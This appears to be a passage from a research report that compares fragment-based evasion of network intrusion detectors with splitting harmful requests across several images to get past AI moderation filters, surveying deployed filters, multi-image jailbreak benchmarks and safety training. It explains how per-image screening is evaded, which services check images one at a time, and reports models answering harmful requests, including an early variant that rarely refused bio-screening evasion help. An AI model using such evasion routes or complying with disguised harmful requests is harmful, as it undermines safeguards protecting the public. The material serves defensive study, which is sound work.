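All those comparisons involved two pieces at a time. Suricata and Snort handle longer sequences by reapplying the rules for pairs as each new piece arrives. In August 2025, Aubard and colleagues tested whether that works. They built a tool that generates all 13 possible arrangements of two pieces and all 409 of three, including those without overlaps. The following results are for TCP, with the detectors again set to the policy for the receiver's operating system.

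| Operating system | Detector | Mismatched pairs (of 13) | Mismatched triplets (of 409) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 11 | Suricata | 0 | 12 |
| Windows 11 | Snort | 0 | 0 |
| Debian 12 (Linux) | Suricata | 0 | 21 |
| Debian 12 (Linux) | Snort | 0 | 15 |
| Solaris 11.4 | Suricata | 1 | 40 |
| Solaris 11.4 | Snort | 1 | 36 |
| OpenBSD 7.6 | Suricata | 0 | 30 |
| OpenBSD 7.6 | Snort | 0 | 42 |

Snort matched OpenBSD on every pair but differed on about a tenth of the triplets, so a detector can have the correct rule for every pair and still rebuild a longer sequence incorrectly. Windows was the only system that Snort matched on every pair and triplet.

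One cause is that some systems join neighbouring pieces to save memory. Suppose a Linux computer is waiting for earlier data and meanwhile receives "The shop ", then "is open", then "is shut today", where the last two pieces start at the same position. Under Debian 12's rules for pairs, a longer new piece replaces an old one with the same starting point, which gives "The shop is shut today". But if the computer has already joined the first two pieces into "The shop is open", the new piece starts in the middle of an old one and runs past its end. Debian then keeps the old data where the two overlap, which gives "The shop is open today". A detector that applies the pair rules without first joining the pieces reconstructs the opposite message.

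Aubard and colleagues tried to predict the triplets by combining the pair rules with habits such as this one. Their programs fully reproduced 25 of the 61 implementations, counting IPv4, IPv6 and TCP separately. They therefore advised detectors to use the pair rules and raise an alarm whenever more than two pieces overlap. It is unclear how many false alarms this would cause, because the latest study of overlaps in real traffic they found was from 2008.

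The tests also revealed ordinary programming errors. In some triplets, Suricata and Snort left a gap in the rebuilt packet where a piece should have been, so no signature could match the missing text. Suricata's developers partly fixed this, while Snort's did not respond to the report. Many operators may not choose policies, and the default settings do worse. Snort's default for IP fragments imitates Linux, but Linux had changed, so the default disagreed with the latest Debian on 66% of the IPv4 test cases, which included many surrounding conditions.

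Oprea (2025), in *Lost in Reassembly*, tested Suricata with 720 sequences of overlapping IPv6 fragments and found that its alerts did not always match the data the receiving computer saw. Timing also remains a weakness. In a separate demonstration, Oprea timed the fragments so that sensitive data passed Suricata's inspection and a receiver controlled by the attacker reassembled them. Ptacek and Newsham had argued in 1998 that timing differences would allow this kind of evasion.

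### Encrypted traffic

Reassembly restores the bytes the sender transmitted, but the detector may not be able to read them. If a browser encrypts its request, a detector between the browser and the server can rebuild every packet correctly and still find no signature because it does not have the key. An attacker who can reach the server over an encrypted connection therefore does not need to fragment anything. The attacks in the April 2025 study require unencrypted content, although overlaps can also disrupt how a detector reads the messages that set up encryption.

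A detector on the receiving computer avoids both difficulties because it can inspect the data after that computer has reassembled and decrypted them. Handley and colleagues considered this option in 2001, but only as a way to resolve ambiguity. They set it aside because a site would have to install and manage a detector on every machine instead of monitoring all its traffic from a few points.

### What made reassembly possible

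Network detectors could adopt reassembly because fragments, unlike the images in a request, come with labels that let a detector put them in order without understanding the text.

The procedure for joining fragments is also public, so a detector's programmers and a server's programmers can implement the same one without consulting each other. Overlapping fragments are an exception, because IPv4 has no binding rule for them.

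Finally, the reassembled packet is easy to check. A detector can check whether the packet is complete and verify its checksum. An attacker can make two different versions pass those checks, but a tester can still compare the detector's version with the receiver's byte by byte. Aubard and colleagues used this kind of comparison to identify the 42 of 409 triplets on which Snort and OpenBSD disagreed.

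## Is a filter that checks each image separately exposed in the same way?

A filter that checks each image separately has the same weakness, and improving the individual checks helps it even less. One fragment of the PHF request contained a recognisable part of the attack, so a detector that searched fragments one at a time could still have caught the request by looking for "phf", though with more false alarms. When every image in a request is harmless alone, there may be no such part to look for.

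### Correct verdicts, wrong decision

Let h(S) be 1 if the images in a set S are harmful when someone views them together, and 0 otherwise. In a request that is harmful only in combination,

h({x₁}) = h({x₂}) = … = h({xₙ}) = 0, while h({x₁, x₂, …, xₙ}) = 1.

A perfect single-image classifier returns the n zeros, so the filter lets the request through although every verdict is correct.

Per-image screening also blocks some harmless requests, because adding an image can never unblock a request. A close-up of a deep cut may look like gore on its own but like part of a first-aid question beside a photograph of a bandage. The filter classifies the close-up the same way in both cases.

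Checking the images in pairs misses harm that needs three. Suppose three cards read "Nobody", "likes" and "Tom". The first two make an unfinished sentence, the first and third make no sense, and the last two are friendly. Only all three, in that order, make an unkind message about Tom. In general, a filter that checks every group of up to k images misses harm that needs k + 1. The number of groups also grows quickly. Twenty images form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and 600 images form almost 36 million groups of three.

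A network detector has an easier task because its signatures have known lengths. For example, "/cgi-bin/phf" has 12 characters, so it can span at most three neighbouring 8-byte fragments. If the fragments arrived in order and without overlaps, a detector could find the signature by joining each set of three neighbouring fragments. Harm can be spread across any number of images, and those images need not be next to each other.

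Per-image screening is exposed because it keeps only "flag" or "pass" for each image, not because it reads the images one at a time. A multimodal model's vision encoder usually reads them separately too, but it passes on enough detail for the language model to compare them. A filter could likewise keep the text it finds in each image, join the texts and check the result, much as a detector rebuilds a packet from its fragments.

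### Lowering the threshold

Most classifiers score each image and flag it if the score is above a threshold. An operator worried about split requests could lower the threshold to flag more images.

If its errors are independent, a filter that wrongly flags a share p of harmless images blocks a harmless request of n images with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Harmful requests whose images, taken one by one, are just like ordinary images are scored the same way, so the filter blocks the same share of them, and its recall on these requests equals its false-positive rate at every threshold.

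| Harmless images flagged | Four-image requests blocked, harmful or harmless | Ten-image requests blocked, harmful or harmless |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.9% | 9.6% |
| 5% | 18.5% | 40.1% |
| 10% | 34.4% | 65.1% |
| 20% | 59.0% | 89.3% |

To catch half of the harmful four-image requests, the operator would have to let the filter flag about 16% of harmless images. The filter would then also block half of all harmless four-image requests.

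Suppose a service receives a million four-image requests, of which 100 are harmful in this way. At p = 1%, the filter blocks about 39,400 requests, and about four of them are harmful. This is one in 10,000, the same proportion as among all the requests, so the operator could do as well by blocking the same number at random.

In real albums, the errors are probably not independent, because photographs taken together tend to look alike. If the filter always misclassified either all four images or none, it would block only 1% of harmless four-image requests, but its recall would also fall. Recall and the rate of blocking harmless requests stay equal if a filter that checks one image at a time cannot distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

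Some images may be weak evidence of a harmful request. A picture of a kitchen knife is harmless, but knives are probably more common in violent requests than in ordinary ones. If the filter flagged 3% of such pictures instead of 1%, it would catch 11.5% of harmful requests containing four of them. It would also block 11.5% of harmless requests containing four, such as those from people selling a set of knives, because it responds to the subject of each picture and not to the combination.

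Google's Model Armor screens requests and answers for AI applications, and customers set the confidence threshold for flagging content. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* does not recommend the lowest, most sensitive threshold even for ordinary moderation categories such as hate speech, because of the high risk of blocking harmless content.

### Checking each image with the user's text

A filter can also check each image together with the user's text, computing f(xᵢ, text) for every image. It can then catch the question about the illegal firework. Chi, Karn and colleagues designed Meta's earlier image filter for combinations of image and text like this one (*Llama Guard 3 Vision*, 2024).

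Checking each image together with the text still misses harm that arises only from combining two images. Suppose a user sends the photographs of the football team and the snails and writes "Make a caption comparing these". One check covers the team and the sentence, the other covers the snails and the sentence, and both combinations are harmless. For a request with ten images, ten such checks cover each image paired with the text but none of the 45 pairs of images.

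The text may at least show that the user wants the model to combine the images. This is weak evidence of harm, because people make the same request about receipts, holiday photographs and the pages of a contract.

Adding text can also change which kinds of harm a filter looks for. According to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), the omni-moderation model can judge an image "in isolation or in conjunction with text" in six categories, covering violence, self-harm and sexual content. The other seven categories apply only to text, even when an image accompanies it. In the sample result on OpenAI's developer reference page *Create moderation*, the violence score applies to both the text and the image, but the harassment score applies only to the text.

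### What deployed filters inspect

Model Armor is the clearest example of a filter that checks each image separately. It began screening images in June 2026 as a preview feature, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*. Each request can contain only one image and no text, so an application screening five photographs and a question has to make six calls and combine the verdicts itself. Google Cloud supports images only in direct calls to Model Armor, so developers who rely on its integrations with other Google services get no image screening from it.

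Google's open filter ShieldGemma 2 also classifies images rather than whole conversations. *ShieldGemma 2* (Zeng, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an image moderation model with 4 billion parameters.

Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety has a service that analyses one image together with up to 1,000 characters of accompanying text, such as a caption. It can also include up to 1,000 characters of text that it reads from the image, but a second image needs a separate call.

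OpenAI's case is less clear because the company does not state how many images omni-moderation accepts in one call, or whether the model compares them. Some developers send it one image at a time. *LLM image moderation API* (2026) describes how abliteration.ai screens requests at its gateway, a service that passes requests on to AI models. According to that page, OpenAI accepts only one image per call, so abliteration.ai sends each image in its own call and the text in another. It rejects the whole request if OpenAI's model flags any of them. The developer steebchen (2026), in *fix*, switched an open-source gateway to the same per-image method in March 2026.

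Sending the text separately has another drawback. According to the abliteration.ai page, the company checks each image for harms including hate, harassment and illicit acts. But omni-moderation checks for these three only in text, so a photograph of the complete note "Nobody wants you here" would get a harassment score of zero, and an attacker would not need to cut the note into four.

Separate calls also create more chances for a check to fail. The gateway that steebchen changed lets a request through if the moderation calls fail. Automated reviewers of the new code warned that if one call timed out, the gateway could discard a flag from another call and pass the request. They also warned that a request with many images would trigger many simultaneous calls, which might exceed OpenAI's rate limits.

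Amazon and Oracle accept several images in one request, but their documentation does not show whether their filters compare the images. According to AWS's *Block harmful images with content filters*, Amazon Bedrock Guardrails takes up to 20 images per request and evaluates only the first 100 words of text in an image. It can also report how many of the images it covered, as AWS's *GuardrailImageCoverage* explains, but a filter could produce that count whether it checks the images separately or together. Oracle's *Add Image Moderation to OCI Generative AI Guardrails* describes a limit of five images and one overall score for the request, but a service could also produce one score by checking each image separately and reporting the highest result.

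At least two filters, Meta's Llama Guard 4 and Alibaba Cloud's *Multimodal Content Moderation Service*, screen images jointly. The Alibaba service, a commercial product for social media, uses a large model to evaluate a post's title, text, images and comments together. Alibaba recommends waiting 30 seconds before requesting results, which is tolerable for a forum post but slow for a chatbot conversation. Lv and colleagues tested composite images on a different Alibaba product, so their results do not cover this service.

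| Filter | Images per call | Takes text in the same call | Judges several images together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Armor | 1 | No | No |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 1 | Yes | No |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 1 | Yes | No |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | Not published; 1 according to abliteration.ai | Yes | Not stated |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Up to 20 | Yes | Not stated |
| Oracle guardrails | Up to 5 | Yes | Not stated |
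| Llama Guard 4 | Several; mostly 2 to 5 in training | Yes | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud post moderation | Up to 30 | Yes | Yes |

These limits matter even for a filter that compares images, because the models accept far more images than the filter does. Suppose an application splits a request of 600 images, the maximum for most Claude models, into 30 batches of 20 and screens each batch jointly. Each batch contains 190 pairs, so the filter examines 5,700 of the request's 179,700 pairs, or about 3%. Overlapping batches could cover every pair, but they would require at least 946 calls, and some groups of three would still never appear in the same batch.

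### FigStep, an early case

Researchers exploited this weakness soon after multimodal chatbots became widely available. When OpenAI released image input for GPT-4V in 2023, it used a tool to read any text in an image and then scored that text for harm. Without this check, a user could avoid the text filter by sending a harmful request as a picture.

In *FigStep*, Gong, Ran and colleagues (2023) tested harmful requests written as text in pictures. In a variant aimed at the text-reading check, they split the picture into several images, none of which contained a harmful phrase. GPT-4V gave harmful answers more often when the picture was split than when it was whole.

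This was literal splitting, and it closely resembles the fragment tests of 1998. The check found no harmful text in any single piece, but the model could put the pieces together. Ptacek and Newsham could see each detector's output, whereas Gong and colleagues saw only GPT-4V's replies. Some of the increase may therefore have come from the model refusing less often rather than the check missing more.

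Filters have since become better at reading images. In one test in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, a filter that accepts images blocked 99 of 100 harmful requests written plainly in an image, while two text-only filters blocked none. Each request was in a single image, so the result does not show how the filter would handle a request split across several. Developers can now use a filter that takes all the images together, though the table shows that this option is far from universal.

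### How common are such requests?

Studies of split harm usually start from images that are harmless alone, which determines in advance how per-image screening will perform. Lv and colleagues generated most of their harmful cases by dividing the visual clues of a harmful scenario among several images and requiring each image to be harmless by itself. Three AI models checked the results, and a label was accepted automatically only if all three agreed. Two human annotators also reviewed each set of images.

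This procedure is right for testing whether a filter can combine clues. But a single-image filter that agreed perfectly with the annotators would have a recall of zero on these cases, because the annotators kept only cases it would miss. That score would result from how the cases were selected and would not measure how many harmful requests the filter misses in use. If 1% of a service's harmful image requests were of this kind, the filter could still catch the other 99%.

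Lv and colleagues relabelled 640 sets of images from two existing collections of visual reasoning questions and judged some of them unsafe. This suggests that harmful combinations can occur without anyone designing them to defeat a filter. It does not show how often they occur in real traffic, because people compile such collections to test reasoning, not to represent what users send.

A company could estimate the rate by running a per-image filter and a joint filter on a random sample of its multi-image requests, then having people review those that only the joint filter flagged. The reviewers would also need to check some requests that neither filter flagged, since a joint filter can miss harmful combinations too. Even a low rate could rise quickly, because anyone who learns that a service checks images one at a time has a reason to split a request.

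## Does the answering model notice harm that is spread across images?

If a split request gets past the filter, the answering model receives every image and the text. In the network case, the receiver was a web server that would run any valid request. A multimodal model can refuse, and if no filter checks its answers, that refusal is the last safeguard.

The answering model also has an advantage over an intrusion detector, which may wrongly predict how another computer will reassemble the pieces. The model works from a single copy of the input, so an attacker cannot get it to judge one version and answer another. It may still fail to understand what the images mean together, in which case its answer will probably be of little use to the attacker, or it may understand them and answer anyway.

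### Results for 19 models

Chen and colleagues built MIR-SafetyBench, a benchmark of 2,676 requests, from 600 openly harmful questions about hate speech, harassment, violence, self-harm, illegal activities and privacy. An automated process rewrote the questions as neutrally worded texts with generated images, so that the harm lay in how the images and the text were related. They then gave the requests to 19 models.

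The table gives the attack success rate for all the requests and for the 280 that use one picture cut into tiles. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. The two single-image models were not designed for requests with several images.

| Model | Type | All requests | Picture cut into tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | Open, reasoning | 87.63% | 88.93% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Open | 85.61% | 88.57% |
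| Skywork-R1V3-38B | Open, reasoning | 85.31% | 88.21% |
| InternVL3-38B | Open | 81.43% | 83.93% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | Open, reasoning | 78.21% | 80.36% |
| InternVL3-8B | Open | 77.80% | 74.64% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct | Open | 74.74% | 77.50% |
| InternVL3-78B | Open | 74.33% | 65.71% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | Open | 74.25% | 82.50% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Open | 74.22% | 80.00% |
| QVQ-72B-Preview | Open, reasoning | 71.11% | 74.29% |
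| GPT-4o | Closed | 69.58% | 61.79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Closed, reasoning | 64.16% | 60.71% |
| Llama3-LLaVA-NeXT-8B | Open, single-image | 60.87% | 60.71% |
| GPT-4o mini | Closed | 58.63% | 49.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed, reasoning | 50.15% | 38.21% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Open, single-image | 46.49% | 37.86% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Closed, reasoning | 39.20% | 32.50% |
| GPT-5.1 | Closed, reasoning | 15.25% | 8.57% |

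Sixteen of the 19 models gave harmful answers to more than half the requests. GPT-5.1 did far better than the rest but still gave harmful answers to 408 requests.

The tiled pictures are the closest match to packet fragments, because the harm is visible once the pieces are reassembled. GPT-5.1 gave harmful answers to 24 of these 280 requests, Gemini 3 Pro Preview to 91 and GLM-4.1V to 249. All six closed models did better on the tiles than on the benchmark as a whole, while nine of the 11 open models designed for several images did worse. A likely explanation is that both groups could often reconstruct the picture, but the closed models were better trained to refuse harmful pictures and could apply that training to the result.

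The strongest models had more trouble with implied harm. GPT-5.1 did worst on "temporal continuity", in which a series of images shows a harmful event unfolding. It answered 83 of those 317 requests (26.18%) harmfully, about three times its rate on the tiles. Gemini 3 Pro Preview also did worst on temporal continuity, with a rate of 53.63%.

Chen and colleagues concluded that relations requiring more abstract, multi-step thinking are riskier, such as decomposition and causality, in which the model has to infer how a harmful outcome came about. Results for the closed reasoning models only partly support this. All four had their lowest attack success rate on analogy, which is surely abstract, since the model has to apply a method from a harmless subject to a harmful one. GPT-5.1's rate on decomposition, 10.43%, was also below its average.

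### Why the other answers were harmless

Chen and colleagues used another AI model, DeepSeek-R1, to sort the harmless answers into their four groups, and reported each group as a share of a model's harmless answers. The table shows the figures for eight of the models, converted to shares of all requests, so each row adds up to about 100%.

| Model | Harmful answer | Refusal that states the harm | Brief refusal | Harmless generalities | Misunderstanding |
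|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 15.2% | 73.8% | 2.3% | 8.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 39.2% | 43.7% | 1.7% | 13.4% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.1% | 36.9% | 0.3% | 11.7% | 0.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 58.6% | 1.1% | 25.9% | 13.2% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4o | 69.6% | 4.0% | 9.1% | 15.7% | 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 85.6% | 1.5% | 0.8% | 11.2% | 0.9% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 87.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.2% | 1.0% |
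| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 46.5% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 26.6% | 24.9% |

LLaVA-v1.5 stated the harm in only 26 of its 1,432 harmless answers, and 666 of those answers were misunderstandings. Its attack success rate is still lower than those of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it looks safer by that measure alone. GLM-4.1V refused and stated the harm for only three of the 2,676 requests.

In the other 18 models, misunderstandings made up less than a quarter of the harmless answers. Most open models more often replied with generalities, such as background science on the topic. Chen and colleagues describe these replies as evasion by a model that understands the request. However, a model that recognised the topic but misunderstood the request could write the same reply, and a judge would have trouble telling evasion from misunderstanding. Misunderstanding may account for 47% to 96% of LLaVA-v1.5's harmless answers,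 depending on how many of its generalities came from misunderstanding the request.

Noticing the harm also doesn't always stop the model from answering. In most of the harmful answers the researchers read, the model went straight to solving the puzzle the images posed, but in some it raised safety concerns and then gave the harmful procedure anyway.

### Does better reasoning make models less safe?

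In *The Side Effects of Being Smart*, Chen and colleagues found that, over much of the range they tested, models that were better at reasoning across images gave more harmful answers. The two single-image models had lower attack success rates than any open model designed for several images. Two reasoning models also had higher rates than the models they were built from. Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking was 3.5 percentage points above Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct, and Skywork-R1V3 was 3.9 points above InternVL3-38B.

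Better understanding could explain part of the rise in harmful answers. Between the two Kimi models, misunderstandings fell from 5.4% of all requests to 2.2%, and harmful answers rose by nearly the same amount. Between InternVL3-38B and Skywork-R1V3, misunderstandings fell by only about 1.5 points, so something else must have contributed. The extra training that taught these models to reason may also have made them less likely to refuse.

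The evidence on whether larger models are safer is mixed. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL did worse than the 3-billion-parameter version, and GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o mini. But the largest of the three InternVL3 models was the safest, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was safer than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash.

GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview are the clearest exceptions, since they reason well and have the lowest rates in the test. Chen and colleagues suggest that the danger is greatest for models working at the edge of their ability, which have little capacity left for safety, while the puzzles are easy for stronger models. If so, harmful answers would rise with ability and then fall. OpenAI and Google may instead have given these models more training to refuse. The benchmark can't separate the two explanations, because the models differ in both ability and safety training.

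To look for signs of overload, the researchers examined attention in four of the open models. When a model generates a token, it assigns each token it can draw on a weight aⱼ, and the weights add up to 1. The entropy of these weights,

H = −Σ aⱼ log aⱼ,

is high when the model spreads its attention widely and low when it concentrates on a few tokens. For requests with several images, harmful answers had lower entropy on average than harmless ones. The difference appeared across many layers of the two chat models, and mainly in the early part of the two reasoning models' answers, where they work through the problem. Single-image requests showed no clear pattern. Harmful and harmless answers were about equally long, so length does not explain the difference.

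This fits the idea that focusing on the puzzle makes a model neglect safety, but the cause could run the other way. Solving the puzzle requires using particular details in the images, while refusing or replying vaguely does not. Low entropy might therefore result from answering the question rather than cause the model to answer it. Chen and colleagues present the finding as a correlation.

Other studies disagree about whether reasoning makes models safer. *DeepSight* (2026) found that reasoning made little difference to safety on text, but that reasoning models were safer than others in multimodal tests. However, it compared the averages of two groups of models that may differ in more than reasoning. Shi, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *MME-Safety*, tested 17 models on 3,801 pairs of one image and one text and found that step-by-step reasoning made the final answers less safe. This test is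 closer to the question, but each pair has only one image, so the models did not have to compare images.

What a model reasons about may matter more than how much it reasons. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026) tested steering a model towards safety in the first steps of its reasoning. On JailbreakV-28K, a collection of attacks that pair adversarial text with varied images, this lowered attack success by up to 57.6% and worked better than suppressing the reasoning or cutting it short. The attacks did not spread harm across several images, but the result suggests that reasoning can help a model refuse if it considers safety early enough.

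### How the selection of cases affects the results

The automated process behind MIR-SafetyBench kept a request only if it drew a harmful answer from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, and revised failed requests for up to five rounds. The benchmark's percentages therefore don't estimate how often an arbitrary split request would succeed. The selection probably raises the rates for similar models, including the two other Qwen2.5-VL models in the test. It may lower the rate for GPT-5.1, because nobody tuned the requests against that model. An attacker who did might succeed more than 15% of the time.

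The same selection complicates the benchmark's comparison between one image and several. Chen and colleagues took 546 of the original questions and gave five models two versions of each, one with the harm in a single image and one with the harm spread across several.

| Model | Single image | Several images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19.4% | 65.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.6% | 59.9% |
| Llama3-LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 26.7% | 57.9% |
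| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 36.6% | 81.5% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 60.3% | 85.5% |

Every model did much worse with several images than with one. Some of that gap reflects stronger attacks, because the multi-image versions had already succeeded against the small model. The researchers describe no such selection for the single-image versions, which they made by a different published method. The indirect wording of the requests may also explain part of the gap, since the rate for Llama3-LLaVA-NeXT more than doubled even though its developers did not design it to relate several images.

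One classifier, HarmBench-Llama-2-13b, judged every answer and also helped select the requests. If it tends to label harmless answers to a certain question as harmful, the selection process is more likely to keep that question, and the classifier may then repeat the mistake with all 19 models. Four people checked samples from each category but not the whole set.

All the benchmark's requests are harmful, so it cannot measure how often a model refuses harmless ones. The closed models' results may also include refusals by their providers' filters, because outsiders can reach these models only through the providers' services.

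### Training models to connect the images

If a model can combine the images but doesn't decline, its developer can train it on examples. *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows why the obvious method works badly. An existing training set, VLGuard, paired harmful images with short refusals, most of them beginning "I'm sorry". After training on it, the open model InternVL2.5-8B became more likely to refuse harmless instructions when they came with an image, even a blank one. It refused 49% of them with a blank white image and 38% with no image.

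They then built a training set of 4,000 requests with two images each. The sample answers describe the images, reason about what they mean together, explain the danger and only then decline or give a warning. Some requests pair images that are harmless separately, such as a camera and a bedroom, which can together suggest covert filming. They also added 500 ordinary questions to preserve the model's general abilities.

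Their test requests also have two images and neutral text. In the easier set of 1,675, the images contain something openly harmful. In the harder set of 510, neither the images nor the text contains anything openly harmful. A third set pairs the text of 100 requests with real photographs.

| Model | Easier set | Harder set | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.21% | 65.29% | 42.00% |
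| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37.31% | 39.41% | 21.00% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 80.12% | 84.51% | 76.00% |
| InternVL2.5-8B after training | 0.24% | 0.20% | 0.00% |

Three other open models trained the same way ended at 2% or lower on every set. More than 96% of the trained models' answers identified and explained the danger, so these were not misunderstandings or reflexive refusals.

The near-zero rates partly reflect how similar the test was to the training, because one automated process produced both, although only the training requests have harmful wording. When the researchers removed privacy and self-harm from the training data, the model still handled those subjects safely. But the remaining training requests had the same structure as the test requests, with two generated images and a sentence connecting them.

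MSSBench, a test from another group, better measures how well the training generalizes. It pairs the same harmless instruction with different images, some of which make the instruction dangerous to follow. The model should help in the safe situations and give a warning in the others.

| Version of InternVL2.5-8B | Correct in safe situations | Correct in unsafe situations |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 99.67% | 3.00% |
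| After VLGuard, short refusals | 63.33% | 60.33% |
| After VLGuard, reasoned refusals | 88.33% | 35.44% |
| After Ding and colleagues' multi-image training | 87.67% | 40.00% |

The multi-image training left the model wrong in 60% of the unsafe situations and lowered its accuracy in safe ones by 12 points. That drop is clearly a trade-off on MSSBench, although the researchers say their method has none, citing a 0.83-point rise in the average score on five tests of general ability. Short refusals did best in unsafe situations but failed more than a third of the safe ones.

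Rewriting VLGuard's short refusals to include reasons brought most of the same benefit, although VLGuard has only one image per request. MSSBench also uses single images, so it may not show what the second image adds. Still, giving reasons in the answers seems to matter a good deal, whether or not the training requests have several images.

Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Safe Unimodal Inputs Collide*, trained the reasoning itself, one step at a time. In their example, a user sends a photograph of two cleaning products and asks for help cleaning a bathroom. A model that starts by calculating quantities may never consider that the products give off a toxic gas when mixed. The method takes the question and the reasoning so far, s, and samples different ways to continue until it has one that ends in a safe answer, c⁺, and one that does not, c⁻. It then trains the model to reduce

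−k log σ(log p(c⁺ | s) − log p(c⁻ | s)),

where p is the probability the model gives a continuation, σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and k sets the strength of the correction. The value falls as the safe continuation becomes more probable relative to the unsafe one. Repeating this at every step shows the model where its reasoning went wrong, whereas training on complete answers shows only that one answer was better than another. Cai and colleagues report that their trained models outperformed leading commercial models on several safety tests. Each of their training requests has one image and a text, so the method remains to be tried on harm that lies between images.

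Some methods change a model's behaviour without retraining it, for example by adding instructions or converting images to text. *ReFrame* (2026) points out that some of these need access that closed models do not allow, and that others treat safety as simply refusing harmful requests.

### Newer models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a test of disallowed requests that combine text and images. GPT-6 Astra generally responded more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It did worse on hate, but the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI ran its safety tests without its separate safeguards, so the results reflect the model's own behaviour. The card does not specify whether any request in the image test contained more than one image.

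The same card describes a test of harm spread over conversations about self-harm and violence, in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent. OpenAI reports significant gains for GPT-6 Astra on all of these tests. This is indirect evidence that newer models are better at combining scattered signs of harm, though relating messages in a conversation may be easier than relating pictures.

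Newer models do not always refuse harmful requests more often than older ones. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, on the model OpenAI released that November. One test, which did not involve images, asked for help evading biological screening. With the biological classifiers turned off, an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused, unlike earlier models such as GPT-6 Astra. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so testing only those would not have shown that the early variant rarely refused without the classifiers.

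## Does checking all the images together close the gap?

Checking all the images together closes much of the gap if the filter is a strong general-purpose model or one trained for the task. Four commercial moderation services missed most of the harm even when they received all the images on one canvas. The filters that caught most of the harm also flagged many harmless sets of images.

Per-image screening is a weak baseline because it flags harmful sets about as often as harmless ones when every image looks ordinary alone. In a test by Lv and colleagues, the best filter that checked the images together caught 92% of harmful sets and flagged about 10% of harmless ones.

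### The image sets

Chen and colleagues tested models that answer requests and did not propose a filter. Lv and colleagues tested filters in July 2026. Their 1,434 unsafe image sets fall into seven categories: regulated goods, such as weapons and drugs (289), hate and extremism (270), violence and conflict (239), self-harm (207), gore (179), financial crime (130) and sexual content (120). The sets contain no text, and the harm is implied, so the results do not show how filters handle requests that are literally split across images.

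The researchers added an equal number of safe sets to test whether filters would flag harmless combinations as harmful. They used 1,147 sets of each kind for training and 287 of each for testing.

GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro helped to label the sets. The human annotators looked at each image alone, then judged the whole set. For unsafe sets, they wrote a short reason based on what the images showed. If two annotators disagreed, they discussed the set with the researchers, who revised or removed it if it remained ambiguous. Revising or removing ambiguous sets makes the labels more reliable, but it makes the test easier than real moderation, where ambiguous cases are common.

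Lv and colleagues then tested the same three models as filters. The automatic labels may favour these models over the others tested, because all three had to agree on each label. The three still failed on 15% to 19% of the test sets, presumably because people labelled many of the harder cases.

### Four commercial services

The services from OpenAI, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent received each set as a composite image.

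| Service | Unsafe sets flagged (recall) | Safe sets flagged (false positives) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 16.38% | 3.48% |
| Baidu | 21.95% | 3.48% |
| Alibaba | 10.45% | 4.88% |
| Tencent | 29.97% | 16.72% |

A service that flagged sets at random would have about the same figure in both columns. Alibaba's figures are less than six points apart. Tencent caught the most unsafe sets but wrongly flagged one safe set in six.

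OpenAI's result partly reflects what its model covers. The model checks for hate and illicit acts only in text, so it cannot flag most pictures of regulated goods, hate or financial crime. These three categories make up 48% of the unsafe sets. If the test has the same mix, about 149 of its 287 unsafe sets belong to the other four categories. The model flagged 47 unsafe sets in total, so its recall in those four categories was at most about 32%. OpenAI publishes accuracy figures for the model only on text, so there is no company result for images to compare with this.

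Llama Guard 4 did even worse. It received the images separately and caught 16 of the 287 unsafe sets (5.57% recall), with two false positives. However, image-only sets do not suit this filter, and Meta does not support its use on AI-generated images, which make up most of the unsafe sets.

Llama Guard 4 also has trouble with single images. *SingGuard* tested it on harmful pictures without text and reported F1 scores well below 0.7 on most of the test sets. F1 combines recall with precision (the share of flagged cases that are harmful), and a perfect filter scores 1. Difficulty relating several images therefore doesn't fully explain the low recall in Lv and colleagues' test.

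Meta's own results are better. In its tests on answers to prompts with several images, Llama Guard 4 had a recall of 61% and a false-positive rate of 9%, according to figures reproduced by NVIDIA, which hosts the filter. Llama Guard 3 Vision, which received only the last image, had a recall about 20 points lower and slightly more false positives. On prompts with a single image, Llama Guard 4's recall was only 10 points higher than Llama Guard 3 Vision's.

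Access to the other images may explain part of the larger advantage, but the two filters also differ in other ways. The answers they checked may also have made the harm explicit.

### Separate images and composites

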